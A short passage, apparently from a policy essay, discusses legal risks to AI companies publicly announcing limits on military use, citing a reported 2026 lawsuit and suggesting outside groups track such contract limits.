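Public statements are safer than private promises, but they also carry some risk. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The suit does not concern military contracts, but if it succeeded, companies might hesitate to announce their limits on military use in case a court treated the announcements as an illegal agreement.

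Outsiders can spread some of the same information without any company making a promise. Reprieve, a human rights group in London, tracked which drug makers had restricted sales to prisons. A similar group could track the limits in AI companies' military contracts, but only if the companies or the Pentagon published those limits.
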